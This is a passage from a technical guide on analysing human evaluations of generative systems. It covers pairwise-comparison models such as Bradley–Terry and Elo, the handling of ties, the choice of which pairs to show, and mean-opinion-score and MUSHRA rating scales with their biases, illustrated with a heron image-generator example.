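Rearranging gives ln(P / (1 − P)) = s_B − s_A. The left side is the log-odds of a win, so a 55% win rate means a score difference of ln(0.55/0.45) = 0.20. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk, 2017) says the choice between the two models matters little in practice.

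Leaderboards often convert the difference to Elo points, a scale from chess on which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. One unit of log-odds equals 400/ln 10, or about 174, Elo points, so B's lead of 0.20 is about 35 points.

| Win rate | Thurstone distance, in units of σ | Bradley–Terry difference | Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 55% | 0.18 | 0.20 | 35 |
| 60% | 0.36 | 0.41 | 70 |
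| 75% | 0.95 | 1.10 | 191 |
| 90% | 1.81 | 2.20 | 382 |

Score differences, unlike win percentages, can be added. If B beats A 55% of the time and C beats B 55% of the time, each win rate corresponds to a score difference of 0.20, so C scores 0.40 higher than A and should beat it 60% of the time, even if no rater ever compares the two.

With several systems, software searches for the scores that make the observed choices most likely. Adding ten to every score would leave the predictions unchanged, so researchers have to fix one score. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), which describes a leaderboard of language models, sets Llama 4 Maverick's score at 1,000. Unanimous results are a problem because a 100% win rate implies an infinite distance between two systems' scores. In simulations, Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk found that keeping unanimous pairs exaggerated the distances between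 systems, while dropping those pairs shrank them. They recommend keeping the pairs but adding a mild assumption that huge distances are unlikely.

The same scores can describe choices among several outputs. In the Luce choice model, which *Accelerated MM Algorithms for Ranking Scores Inference from Comparison Data* (2019) presents as a generalisation of Bradley–Terry, a system's chance of being chosen is exp(s) divided by the sum of exp(s) over all the systems shown. If B scores 0.20 higher than three equal rivals, it should win 29% of four-way choices, compared with 25% if all four were equal. The related Plackett–Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices, in which the rater picks the best, then the best of the rest, and so on.

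### Counting ties

Suppose 100 raters compare A and B with a tie button available, and 40 choose B, 30 choose A and 30 call a tie. B's result depends on what the researchers do with the ties. *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) lists three simple rules:

| Rule | B's win rate | Score difference | Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop ties | 40/70 = 57% | 0.29 | 50 |
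| Count a tie as half a win for each | 55/100 = 55% | 0.20 | 35 |
| Count a tie as a full win for each | 70/130 = 54% | 0.15 | 27 |

The same 100 answers would meet the makers' 55% target under the first two rules but not under the third. The makers should therefore choose a rule before collecting data and publish all three counts, so that readers can apply a different rule.

Statistical models can also include the tie as an outcome of its own. Davidson's 1970 extension of Bradley–Terry sets the three probabilities in the proportions

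B wins : A wins : tie = exp(s_B) : exp(s_A) : ν × exp((s_A + s_B)/2),

where ν (the Greek letter nu) measures how prone raters are to call ties. In the example, the ratio of 40 wins to 30 gives s_B − s_A = 0.29. The number of ties divided by the geometric mean of the wins gives ν = 30/√(40 × 30) = 0.87. With that ν, the model predicts 30% ties between equal systems but only 22% when one system wins 88% of the decisive choices.

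Davidson's model gives the same score difference as dropping ties because it preserves Luce's choice axiom. Under this axiom, as *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties* (2019) explains, the odds between two options do not depend on which other options are available. Removing the tie button should therefore leave B's odds against A at 40 to 30.

An older model by Rao and Kupper assumes that raters call a tie when the difference they perceive is too small to matter, and that without a tie button they would choose based on that small difference. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) compares this model with Davidson's. Applied to the same counts, Rao and Kupper's formula gives a score difference of 0.22, which implies that B would win 55.5% of forced choices, compared with 57% under Davidson's model. Researchers could test which prediction is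 closer to raters' actual choices by giving a random half of the raters no tie button, though detecting a gap this small would take thousands of judgments.

*A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* unexpectedly found that Davidson's more elaborate model fitted clearly worse than the simple rules. But its data were the results of algorithms on benchmark datasets, which provide little evidence about when people call a tie.

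### Whether to force a choice

Forcing a choice can capture preferences too weak for raters to report when they can call a tie. If raters who would have called a tie have no preference, they will split about evenly and the result will match the half-win rule. If they lean slightly towards B, they will choose B more often than A.

Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk simulated raters who answered "no preference" whenever a difference fell below a personal threshold, and they split each such answer evenly between the two systems. The tie option made the estimates look more precise, but it consistently understated the differences between systems, and this error outweighed the gain. They therefore recommend two-way choice without ties. Part of the error came from splitting ties evenly. A better tie model could reduce it, but researchers would then need extra trials with pairs of identical images to learn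 how readily raters call a tie.

The main argument against forcing a choice is that it hides how many users see no difference between A and B. If most see none, replacing A may not be worth the expense for a developer, even if B wins 55% of forced choices. Forcing also makes indifferent users click at random, which makes each judgment less informative.

A tie can reflect an easy prompt rather than two equally good systems. For example, a strong model and a weak one can both give a perfect answer when asked for the capital of France. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied three sets of votes from Arena in which 30% to 40% were ties. Rating systems normally move two models' scores closer together after a tie. Skipping those updates slightly improved predictions of later votes, with relative gains in accuracy averaging 0.5% to 3% across four rating systems.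 Ties were 37% more likely on the easiest prompts and 35% more likely on the most objective ones, but hardly more likely between models with similar ratings.

Ties are also more common when two systems produce similar outputs. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.8 million Arena votes and found ties in 44% of comparisons between versions of the same model, against 35% for unrelated models. The gap persisted in most comparisons of related and unrelated pairs whose scores were similarly close.

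A strict choice suits the heron study because its claim is about the share of choices B wins. On some trials, the software could then ask whether the choice reflected a strong preference, a slight one or a guess. Because this question comes after the choice, the makers keep the forced-choice result and learn how many users might not care.

### Which pairs to show

Comparing n systems requires n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is one pair for two systems, 45 for ten and 190 for twenty. Divided evenly among 45 pairs, the heron study's 1,200 judgments would give each pair only about 27.

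Raters do not have to compare every pair of systems. As *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) explains, Bradley–Terry scores, unlike raw win rates, account for the strength of a system's opponents and can predict the result for a pair that nobody compared. The comparisons must still link all the systems. For the scores to be finite, each group must also have won at least once against the other, however researchers divide the systems into two groups. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) deals with data that do not meet this condition.

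If researchers know the rough order in advance, they can compare only neighbours. Ten systems then need nine pairs, with about 133 judgments each. In Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk's simulations of five evenly spaced systems, comparing only neighbours gave steadier scores with similar accuracy for the same total number of judgments. But errors build up along the chain, so the distance between the top and bottom systems is the least certain.

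Comparing every system with one reference also takes nine pairs, if the reference is one of the ten. This design works best when the reference is similar in quality to the other systems. If a system beats the reference with probability P, the variance of its estimated log-odds after N judgments is roughly 1/(N × P × (1 − P)). A system that beats the reference 95% of the time therefore needs about five times as many judgments as an evenly matched one for the same precision.

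Neither nine-pair design can test whether one score per system is adequate, because neither the chain nor the reference design contains a loop of pairs in which the score differences have to agree. A connected design has (pairs − systems + 1) independent loops, which comes to 36 when raters see all 45 pairs. Adding even two or three pairs that close loops would provide some check.

In adaptive pairing, software uses the answers so far to choose the next pair. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), which introduced the site now called Arena, described one such method. Scale AI uses a similar rule, in which the chance of selecting a pair is proportional to

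√(V/N) − √(V/(N + 1)),

where N is the number of votes on the pair so far and V is the estimated variance of its win rate. This is the expected drop in the standard error from one more vote. If two pairs have the same variance, a pair with 25 votes is about eight times as likely to come up as one with 100.

Adaptive pairing can save many judgments when there are many similar systems. *Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help* (2016) analysed n systems whose neighbouring scores differ by about 1/n. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of comparisons needed grows with n² for an adaptive method and with n³ for one that picks pairs at random. Doubling the number of systems multiplies the work by four instead of eight. *Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation* (Webb and Picinali, 2025) compared pairing methods for audio tests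 on simulated data. Among established methods, Bayesian sampling, which updates a probability distribution over the scores as answers arrive, produced the most robust scores.

The savings make simple percentages harder to interpret. Suppose A and B are equally good, and the software shows the pair a second time only if B wins the first. Half the time, B loses the first comparison and finishes with a 0% win rate. The other half, B wins the first and has an even chance of winning the second, so its win rate averages 75%. B's observed win rate therefore averages 37.5%, although its true rate is 50%, because the software stops after a first loss and no later win can offset it.

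Bakshi and colleagues point out that the usual method of fitting Bradley–Terry scores remains valid as long as the choice of pairs depends only on votes already recorded. This assumes that the model is right. If one score per system is only an approximation, the fitted scores depend on which pairs raters saw most. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a policy updated in April 2026, says that the site samples public models roughly uniformly, shows new and leading models more often, and reweights the votes to keep the scores unbiased. Reweighting corrects for an uneven mix of pairs, but if the model is wrong, a single score per system will still fit some pairs poorly.

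### What the scores leave out

A forced choice produces a winner even when both outputs are bad, such as two pictures of a three-legged heron. Arena lets voters answer "both are bad", but that information is missing from the scores if researchers treat the answer as an ordinary tie. Scale AI offers four options, including "both good" and "both bad", and its ranking model counts each of those two as half a win.

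People can also start rejecting both answers more often while their preferences between them stay the same. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) followed pairs of unchanged language models on Arena from May 2023 to August 2024. Within the same pairs, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month in blind voting. In 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner stayed flat. A forced choice can therefore produce a steady ranking even as users grow less satisfied with both answers.

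A system's score also depends on which other systems are in the study, which matters especially when comparing two versions of one generator. Bakshi and colleagues compared direct votes between related models with the results predicted from the models' overall scores. Between versions of the same model, the log-odds of winning were 1.37 times as large as predicted. At that ratio, a predicted 55% win rate becomes 57%. In one extreme case, a preview version of the model Yi-Large had a predicted win rate of 55% against the later version but won 65% of 229 decisive votes.

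One explanation, using Thurstone's model, is that near-copies share most of their strengths and faults, so a rater's impressions of them are correlated and the choice depends on the few details that differ. If the correlation is ρ, the σ√2 in the formula becomes σ√(2(1 − ρ)), and the same difference in quality produces a more lopsided vote. The size of the effect depends partly on how ties are treated. It was 1.37 with ties dropped, 1.21 under Davidson's model and 1.19 with ties counted as half wins. In any case, the makers should compare A and B directly instead of inferring the result from each version's place on a leaderboard.

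### Circular preferences

Some sets of preferences do not fit on a single scale at all. Suppose 30 raters judge A's realistic heron, B's accurate one and C's watercolour, and fall into three equal groups:

| Raters | What they care about most | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Realism | A, B, C |
| 10 | The flood | B, C, A |
| 10 | Beauty | C, A, B |

Suppose 30 raters each have a consistent ranking of three outputs, and A beats B by 20 votes to 10, B beats C by 20 to 10, and C beats A by 20 to 10. The group's preferences then form a cycle, which voting theorists call the Condorcet paradox. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) uses this kind of example to show that a single score per output cannot represent some group preferences.

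In the Bradley–Terry model, a 20–10 win means a score difference of ln 2 ≈ 0.69. If A leads B by 0.69 and B leads C by 0.69, A must lead C by 1.39 and beat it 80% of the time, but A beats C only 33% of the time. The model fits these results best by giving all three systems the same score and predicting 50% for every pair, which is wrong by 17 percentage points each time. A reader who saw only the three equal scores would conclude that nobody could choose between the images.

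One person's preferences can also be circular. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk note that this usually happens when outputs have several important qualities and the person judges different pairs by different qualities.

To test for circular preferences, researchers can fit Bradley–Terry scores, simulate many sets of votes from them, and check whether the real votes are more circular than the simulated ones. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) applied this test to 15,001 decisive Arena votes on 74 pairs of models, using 2,000 simulations. The paper cautions that pooling votes across prompts and people can itself create circular patterns, as in the heron example.

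More flexible models, such as the one in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024), can represent circles by giving each output several numbers instead of one. But Bakshi and colleagues found that such models predicted new Arena votes almost no better than Bradley–Terry. Circles may therefore be a minor problem when results are averaged over many prompts and voters, but the Arena result is weak evidence about a study with 30 raters and three very different styles of heron. With only three generators, the makers can publish all three head-to-head win rates next to the scores.

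## Rating designs, reference samples and drifting scales

Unlike a forced choice, ratings show whether both generators' herons are good or both are poor. They also measure how large the difference between systems is.

The number of ratings needed grows only in proportion to the number of systems. Rating ten systems takes ten judgments per prompt, about as many as the nine-pair designs need and far fewer than comparing every pair requires. An eleventh system adds one rating, or ten comparisons if raters see every pair. These advantages depend on raters using the scale the same way from one test to the next, which they often don't.

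### The main formats

The mean opinion score (MOS) comes from telephone engineering. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, publishes the standards for it. The main one still in force is *Methods for subjective determination of transmission quality* (1996), known as P.800. In its best-known format, category rating, listeners hear each clip on its own and rate it excellent (5), good (4), fair (3), poor (2) or bad (1). If ten listeners give a clip two 5s, four 4s, three 3s and one 2, its MOS is 37/10 = 3.7. A system's MOS is the average over all its clips.

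ITU's newer standard P.808, *Subjective evaluation of speech quality with a crowdsourcing approach* (2021), adapts the method to crowd workers, who listen at home on their own devices. ITU regards these tests as a complement to laboratory tests. P.808 also covers degradation ratings, in which people judge how much worse a processed clip is than the original, and comparison ratings, in which they judge how much better or worse one clip is than another.

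Studies of generated text often use Likert items, which are questions with numbered answers, usually from 1 to 5. Strictly, a Likert scale is a set of such items, but many researchers use the term for a single item. Other studies use a continuous slider, typically from 0 to 100, which lets raters record differences too small to change a five-point score.

The most elaborate common format is MUSHRA ("multi-stimulus test with hidden reference and anchor"), set out in ITU's *Method for the subjective assessment of intermediate quality level of audio systems* (2015). In each trial, the listener can play an original recording, labelled as the reference, and several unlabelled versions of it. These include the output of every system in the test, a second copy of the original (the hidden reference) and two anchors. One anchor is the original with frequencies above 3.5 kHz removed, and the other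 is the original with those above 7 kHz removed. The listener switches freely between the versions and gives each a score from 0 to 100 on a slider divided into five bands, from bad to excellent.

With eight systems, a listener scores 11 clips. The ITU recommends no more than 12 signals in a trial and excerpts of about ten seconds. Afterwards, researchers exclude anyone who scored the hidden reference below 90 on more than 15% of the excerpts, or the 7 kHz anchor above 90 on more than 15%. Listeners hear small differences more easily when they compare all the versions together than when they rate one clip at a time.

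### How scores drift

Raters tend to spread their scores over the whole scale, whatever range of quality they see, which is called range-equalising bias. Suppose three image generators have true qualities of 60, 75 and 90 out of 100, and raters always give the worst images in a test a 1, the best a 5, and the rest scores in proportion to their quality. In a test that also includes generators with qualities of 0 and 100, the three score 3.4, 4.0 and 4.6. In a test of only those three, they score 1, 3 and 5. The gap between the first two grows from 0.6 points to 2, although their images are the same.

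Real raters stretch the scale less than this. In *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, Cooper and Yamagishi (2023) measured how much they stretch it. They started from an existing test in which listeners had rated clips from 187 sources, mostly speech synthesisers and voice converters from more than a decade of research. They ranked the sources by score, kept roughly the top half and had new listeners rate the original clips from those sources, then repeated the process until 11 sources remained. Five of the 11 were recordings of natural speech. The 200 new listeners were all native English speakers, and each took part in only one session.

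| Systems in the test | Listeners | Ratings per system | Significantly different pairs among the top 11 | Largest fall from a system's original MOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 187 (original test) | 304 | 304 | 2 | – |
| 93 | 64 | 128 | 11 | 1.05 |
| 46 | 64 | 256 | 17 | 1.11 |
| 23 | 48 | 384 | 25 | 0.89 |
| 11 | 24 | 384 | 25 | 1.28 |

In the original test, no clip from the top 11 systems received a 1. When listeners heard only those 11, they gave many 1s. The lowest-ranked of these systems fell by 1.28 points although its clips had not changed, and no system rose by more than 0.15. Listeners still gave high scores more often than low ones, so they kept some absolute sense of quality.

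The number of significantly different pairs among the top 11 systems rose from 2 to 25, out of a possible 55. More ratings can't explain the first step, from 2 to 11, because the 93-system test had fewer than half as many ratings per system as the original. They may explain part of the later steps. Cooper and Yamagishi's Bonferroni correction may also have contributed, because it requires stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows. The original 187 systems make 17,391 pairs, so if the correction covered every pair in each test, the larger tests had a much stricter threshold.

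The order of the top 11 systems also changed. Its rank correlation with the original order was 0.83 in the 93-system test and 0.31 in the 11-system test. The two pairs that had differed significantly in the original test kept their order, so the changes were among systems that the original test had not separated. The system with the 1.28-point fall came last in both of the smallest tests, and Cooper and Yamagishi suspect that its original rank was unreliable. Chance alone is unlikely to explain such a large fall, because if individual scores vary with a standard deviation of about one point, the average of 304 scores has a standard error of only about 0.06.

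Better competitors can lower an old system's score in the same way. Cooper and Yamagishi describe an earlier study in which listeners re-rated three systems from a 2013 speech competition alongside four modern ones. The old systems kept their order, but their scores fell by a full point, and the difference between two of them was no longer significant.

Range-equalising bias may explain why Tacotron 2, a well-known speech synthesiser, seems to have got worse. Its developers reported a MOS of 4.53 in 2018, but later papers reported 4.20 in 2020 and 3.01 in 2022. Cooper and Yamagishi offer the bias only as a possible explanation. They warn that a direct comparison is "not at all valid", because the tests had different listeners, sentences, training data, system configurations and even rating-scale steps. The figures are evidence that a MOS means little outside its own test, but they are weaker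 evidence that any one bias caused the fall.

Cooper and colleagues therefore tell reviewers not to accept comparisons with a MOS from another paper. Researchers who want to compare their system with an older one should include both in the same test. This reduces the work that ratings save, because B's makers would need new ratings of A even if they had rated it last year. If they test only A and B, they should also put little weight on the size of the gap, since the narrow range may have exaggerated it.

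### Fixing the scale with anchors

Anchors give raters fixed points of known quality, which reduces drift in the scale but doesn't eliminate it. Cooper and Yamagishi cite an experiment in which MUSHRA scores changed with the number of good and bad clips in the test, even though the anchors stayed the same.

In *MUSHRA-1S*, Lechler and Balić (2025) tried to remove the influence of other systems by showing raters one system at a time, always beside the same reference and anchor. Researchers can then add systems without making any trial longer, whereas Lechler and Balić find that standard MUSHRA with crowd workers works best with five or six clips per trial. They tested the method on speech codecs, which compress recordings for transmission, using 100 recordings and paid crowd workers. They also had the same codecs rated by standard MUSHRA and on the five-point scale.

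In a test of four similar codecs, the average scores from MUSHRA-1S and standard MUSHRA differed by at most 0.53 points out of 100. Both methods showed a significant difference between two codecs that the five-point ratings did not separate. The scores agreed partly because the researchers had rescaled the MUSHRA-1S results to give the anchor and the reference the same averages as in the standard test. They also treated standard MUSHRA scores as correct, so the experiment could not reveal any bias that the two methods share.

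To find out how many responses they needed, Lechler and Balić collected about 30 for each of the 100 recordings, using an experimental codec of very uneven quality. The overall average stabilized after about six responses per recording, or about 600 in total. They suggest about 15 per recording for studies that need more precision. Six responses are too few to give a precise score for any one recording.

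Lechler and Balić got a result they could not explain when they compared four high-quality codecs, first with a low-quality anchor and then with a better one. With the low-quality anchor, a codec called Stablecodec scored below one called ESC in MUSHRA-1S but not in standard MUSHRA. The pattern remained after they checked for unusual raters and differences in the set-up, collected more responses for the standard test and reran MUSHRA-1S for both codecs. With the better anchor, Stablecodec scored above ESC in both methods. Lechler and Balić suspect that the particular distortions of the low-quality anchor affected how people heard the codecs, but Stablecodec had also scored lower in the five-point test, where raters had no anchor beside each clip.

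Drifting scales matter to anyone who wants to track quality over time. Lechler and Balić suggest rescaling each round of tests so that the anchor and the reference keep constant scores. For example, if the anchor and reference score 30 and 90 in the first round but 40 and 90 in the second, a system that scores 65 in the second round is halfway between them. Its rescaled score is 60, which is halfway between 30 and 90. Rescaling can correct a uniform shift or stretch, but not a change in which of two codecs scores higher. The ITU advises against using additional anchors to rescale results between tests.

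Describing clips as "anchors" during training can change listeners' scores. In *Expanding and Analyzing ODAQ*, Dick, Thompson and colleagues (2025) added ratings by 16 students to an open collection of audio quality scores. They trained two groups of eight with the same sounds, but told only one group that the 3.5 and 7 kHz clips were anchors. None of the clips were labelled in the test. Some trials compared clips with different high-frequency cut-offs, so the anchors fitted into the series. In other trials, the anchors stood out because the clips beside them had different kinds of distortion.

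The students who had learned the word rated the anchors more than ten points lower in trials where the anchors stood out than in trials where they didn't. The other students, and 26 experienced listeners, mostly rated the anchors similarly in both kinds of trial. The two groups of students identified the reference equally well. The groups were small and came from one university, so the ten points are a rough estimate, but leaving the word out of the training has no downside. Dick and colleagues note that the word appears in the ITU's instructions to listeners.

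### When a named reference lowers scores

MUSHRA was designed for compressed audio, where the original recording is the best possible result. The ITU defines basic audio quality, the main thing listeners judge, as covering "any and all detected differences between the reference and the object". For a codec, a difference from the original is a fault, but a synthetic voice can pause in different places or stress different words than a human recording and sound just as good.

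In *Rethinking MUSHRA*, Varadhan, Gulati and colleagues (2024) found that listeners penalised speech for differing from the reference recording, which they called reference-matching bias. In a standard MUSHRA test in Tamil, 100 listeners gave a human recording an average of 85.2 and the best synthesiser, StyleTTS 2, 71.4. In a separate test, 15 listeners compared the two without knowing which was which, on a scale from −3 to +3, and put the synthesiser ahead by 0.24. In English, StyleTTS 2 was nine points behind the human in MUSHRA but 0.21 ahead in blind comparisons.

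The researchers then ran MUSHRA again without the labelled reference, keeping the hidden copy among the clips. In Tamil, the gap between the human recording and StyleTTS 2 shrank from 13.8 points to 2.1. In Hindi, the gap between the human recording and the best synthesiser fell from 16.5 to 7.6. Most of the change came from lower scores for the human recording, which suggests that the labelled reference had helped listeners recognise the hidden copy and give it a high score. The synthesisers kept their order in both languages, so a study that needed only a ranking would have reached the same result with either version of the test.

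The rule for excluding raters makes the bias worse. A listener who prefers the synthesiser may often score the hidden reference below 90 and be excluded as a result. When Varadhan and colleagues applied stricter versions of the rule to their Hindi data, the reference's average rose and the synthesisers' averages fell. This is the same mistake as choosing attention checks that people with minority tastes will fail.

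The standard 3.5 kHz anchor also caused trouble. Hindi listeners gave it 70.8, a higher score than any of the three synthesisers received, probably because it kept the human speaker's rhythm and intonation. For Tamil, the researchers made a much worse anchor from synthetic speech with flat pitch, mispronunciations and missing words. It scored 20.1, but the synthesisers' scores stayed well below the human's. Varadhan and colleagues conclude that it may be better to leave anchors out. Their evidence is thin, since they tried each anchor in a different language. Cooper and colleagues also point out that without anchors a MUSHRA-like test is as relative as a MOS.

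Another remedy is to give raters more guidance. Varadhan and colleagues had 20 listeners per language count errors, such as skipped words and unnatural pauses, and rate qualities such as liveliness. A formula then combined these into one score. The standard deviation of the scores fell by 43% in Hindi and 53% in Tamil, though trials took nearly twice as long. In English, where the researchers used the same scoresheet but did not label the reference, the spread did not fall significantly. A formula also fixes how much each fault matters, which is useful for finding out what is wrong with a voice, but a preference study normally lets raters decide that for themselves.

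The heron prompt has no original image to serve as a reference. If B's makers labelled a photograph as the reference, raters would judge how closely each image resembled it, and a good watercolour would score poorly. The makers could instead mix a few unlabelled images of known quality into the test, including poor ones and excellent ones in different styles. Using the same images in every study would show whether the scale had drifted, though not exactly how to correct for it.

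### The objection to averaging

A MOS treats the five labels as equally spaced numbers. The labels are ordinal, meaning that they have an order but no fixed distances between them. "Good" is better than "fair", but nobody knows whether it is better by as much as "fair" is better than "poor". Suppose 100 raters judge each generator, and their experience of the labels matches the third column below:

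| Label | Usual score | Value to the raters | Ratings of A | Ratings of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Good | 4 | 3.5 | 0 | 60 |
| Fair | 3 | 3 | 100 | 0 |
| Poor | 2 | 1 | 0 | 40 |
| Bad | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the usual scores, B rates higher than A, 3.2 to 3.0. On the raters' own values, A rates higher, 3.0 to 2.5, because a poor image bothers them much more than a good one pleases them. More ratings would not fix this, because they would reduce random error without changing the spacing of the labels.

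Rounding ratings can reverse the order of two systems even when the labels are equally spaced. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, imagine a rater who values each output between 0 and 5 and rounds that value up to a whole number. Suppose half of system B's images are worth 2.0 to the rater and half are worth 3.0, so B's true average and its average rating are both 2.5. If all of system A's images are worth 2.1, the rater gives each a 3, and A wins despite being worse. This can happen only if the true averages are less than one point apart, as they often are when a new system is a small improvement on an old one.

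A slider avoids most of the rounding, but raters still use it differently. As with graded preferences, one person who moves the slider a long way can outweigh several who move it a little. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky argue that raters' scores can be combined safely only if everyone agrees on which outputs are best and worst and gives them the same scores. A translation study might use a correct and an incorrect translation as those endpoints, but a story or a picture of a heron has no single best version.

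They propose asking about whole systems instead. Each person reads several outputs from both systems, then estimates from 0 to 100 the chance that one system is the better writer. The researchers average these estimates and test whether the result differs from 50%. As a check, they can also ask the reverse question and exclude anyone whose two answers add up to more than 110%.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky tested this method on stories by people and by four sizes of GPT-3. Ninety crowd workers each read stories for five prompts, rated them from 1 to 5 and compared the systems directly. The researchers expected each larger model to beat the next smaller one, people to beat the smallest model, and people and the largest model to tie. The direct comparisons of systems matched all five expectations, and the larger model averaged 69%, 63% and 57.5% in the three comparisons between neighbouring sizes.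 The five-point ratings matched only two and put the largest model significantly ahead of people.

The test depends on those expectations being right. They came from earlier research, and these readers may have liked the largest model's stories better than the human ones. The averages are also not win rates, because they partly reflect how much evidence people had. In a second experiment with generated images, people moved further from 50% when they saw more examples from each system, though those who saw only one example from each were surprisingly confident. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky recommend at least four examples, and acknowledge that the method does not measure how much better the preferred system is. B's makers could use it as a second question, but not to test a claim about winning 55% of choices.

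### When averages are good enough

Averages over many ratings often rank systems correctly despite these problems, because a clearly better system usually gets more high ratings and fewer low ones. Suppose the shares of ratings from bad to excellent are 10%, 20%, 40%, 20% and 10% for A, and 5%, 15%, 35%, 30% and 15% for B. B has the larger share at "poor or better", "fair or better", "good or better" and "excellent", so any values that keep the labels in order will give B the higher average. In the earlier example, B led at "good or better" but trailed at "fair or better", so which system had the higher average depended on the spacing between the values.

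Averages can also be very repeatable within a test. When Varadhan and colleagues included the same synthesiser twice without telling the listeners, its two averages were 69.0 and 68.5. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky recount a 2016 trial at WMT, an annual machine translation competition, in which average slider ratings from 0 to 100 ranked systems much as people's pairwise choices did. The organisers adopted ratings the following year. Translation suits ratings unusually well, though, because raters can check each output against a correct version.

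The ITU lets researchers report either means or medians, depending on how the scores are distributed. Cooper and colleagues class both MOS and MUSHRA scores as ordinal and recommend statistical tests that use only their order. If B's makers collect five-point ratings, they can report the average as a summary, along with the share of images that received each label. Readers could then see whether B leads at every level and how many of its heron images people rated "bad".

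## What happens when the same outputs are judged both ways

Suppose B's makers asked one group of raters to choose between the heron images and another group to rate them from 1 to 5. If raters chose B more often but A had the higher average rating, the makers would not know which result to believe. Several research teams have collected both kinds of judgment on the same outputs. Raters usually agreed more when choosing than when rating, but the teams often collected many more choices than ratings. In a study of legal writing, much of the advantage of choices was tied to the length of the texts.

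### How well raters agree

*Comparing Rating Scales and Preference Judgements in Language Evaluation* (Belz and Kow, 2010) reports three pairs of experiments on computer-generated text. In one experiment of each pair, people rated single texts. In the other, they saw two texts and moved a slider towards the one they preferred, moving it further the stronger their preference. The table gives agreement between raters as Kendall's W, which is 1 when all raters rank the systems identically and close to 0 when their rankings are unrelated. Each cell lists the figure for ratings first, then the one for preferences.

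| Texts | Trials | Agreement on clarity | Significant differences in clarity | Agreement on fluency | Significant differences in fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia introductions | 300, 300 | 0.54, 0.72 | 19, 26 (of 45) | 0.76, 0.73 | 27, 24 (of 45) |
| Weather forecasts | 484, 1,210 | 0.50, 0.63 | 24, 34 (of 55) | 0.53, 0.54 | 23, 32 (of 55) |
| Descriptions of furniture and faces | 896, 3,136 | 0.47, 0.57 | 7, 19 (of 28) | 0.68, 0.65 | 15, 22 (of 28) |

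The preference experiments had 2.5 times as many trials as the rating experiments for the forecasts and 3.5 times as many for the descriptions, and more trials would reveal more differences in any format. The Wikipedia experiments had equal numbers of trials, and preferences did better than ratings on clarity but slightly worse on fluency. Belz and Kow think clarity is hard to judge in a text seen alone. They partly attribute the fluency result to the design, which compared each system's text only with the human-written original.

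In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had the same raters use both formats. They recruited 15 specialists in Chinese painting, five for each of three genres. Each group judged 50 paintings, none of them AI outputs, on five aspects such as brushwork and composition. The specialists first rated every painting from 1 to 5. After two days' rest, they compared 612 of the 1,225 possible pairs in their genre and chose a winner or a tie on each aspect. The researchers turned each specialist's answers into rankings. Kendall's W, which measures agreement between rankings, averaged 0.795 for rankings based on choices and 0.697 for rankings based on ratings.

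The specialists spent about 108 hours on the choices and 7 on the ratings. On each aspect, a painting appeared in about 24 of a specialist's pairs but received only one rating, so random errors had far more chance to cancel out in the rankings based on choices. To correct for this, Zhao and colleagues converted the ratings into choices on the same 612 pairs. If a specialist had rated one painting 4 and another 3, the first counted as the winner. All five specialists agreed on 42.4% of the real choices and 28.7% of the converted ones. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, was 0.373 for the real choices and 0.306 for the converted ones.

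This control compares individual judgments, so the choices no longer benefit from averaging, and the remaining gap is fairly good evidence that the format itself matters. However, the control does not equalise effort. The 612 converted choices all come from 50 ratings, so one careless rating affects about 24 of them. In 108 hours, the specialists could have rated every painting about 15 times. The ratings also always came first, so the specialists knew the paintings better by the time they compared them.

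Zhao and colleagues still needed the ratings, because choices alone could not establish how good any painting was, and nobody had compared a landscape with a figure painting. For each combination of genre and aspect, they selected three to six paintings, at levels 2, 3 and 4, whose ratings the specialists had agreed on most. They used these paintings as anchors to place the rankings on the five-point scale. Two statistical methods then gave scores that differed by 0.16 points on average, compared with 0.28 without the anchors. Both methods used the same anchors, so their similar results are not evidence that the anchors had the right scores.

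### Comparing while marking errors

Raters can also compare outputs without simply picking a winner. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) had professional translators judge machine translations in three formats. In the first, they marked the type and severity of each error in a single translation, and the researchers calculated a score from the marks. In the second, they marked errors in two translations side by side. In the third, they marked no errors and said whether one translation was better, much better or about the same. The same three translators judged each translation in every format.

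| | One translation, errors marked | Two translations, errors marked | Two translations, preference only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha), Chinese to English | 0.218 | 0.251 | 0.238 |
| Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha), English to German | 0.235 | 0.359 | 0.240 |
| Ties, Chinese to English | 7.4% | 16.6% | 18.6% |
| Ties, English to German | 6.9% | 11.5% | 16.2% |
| Pairs of systems with a significant difference, out of 10 | 6 | 6 | 8 |

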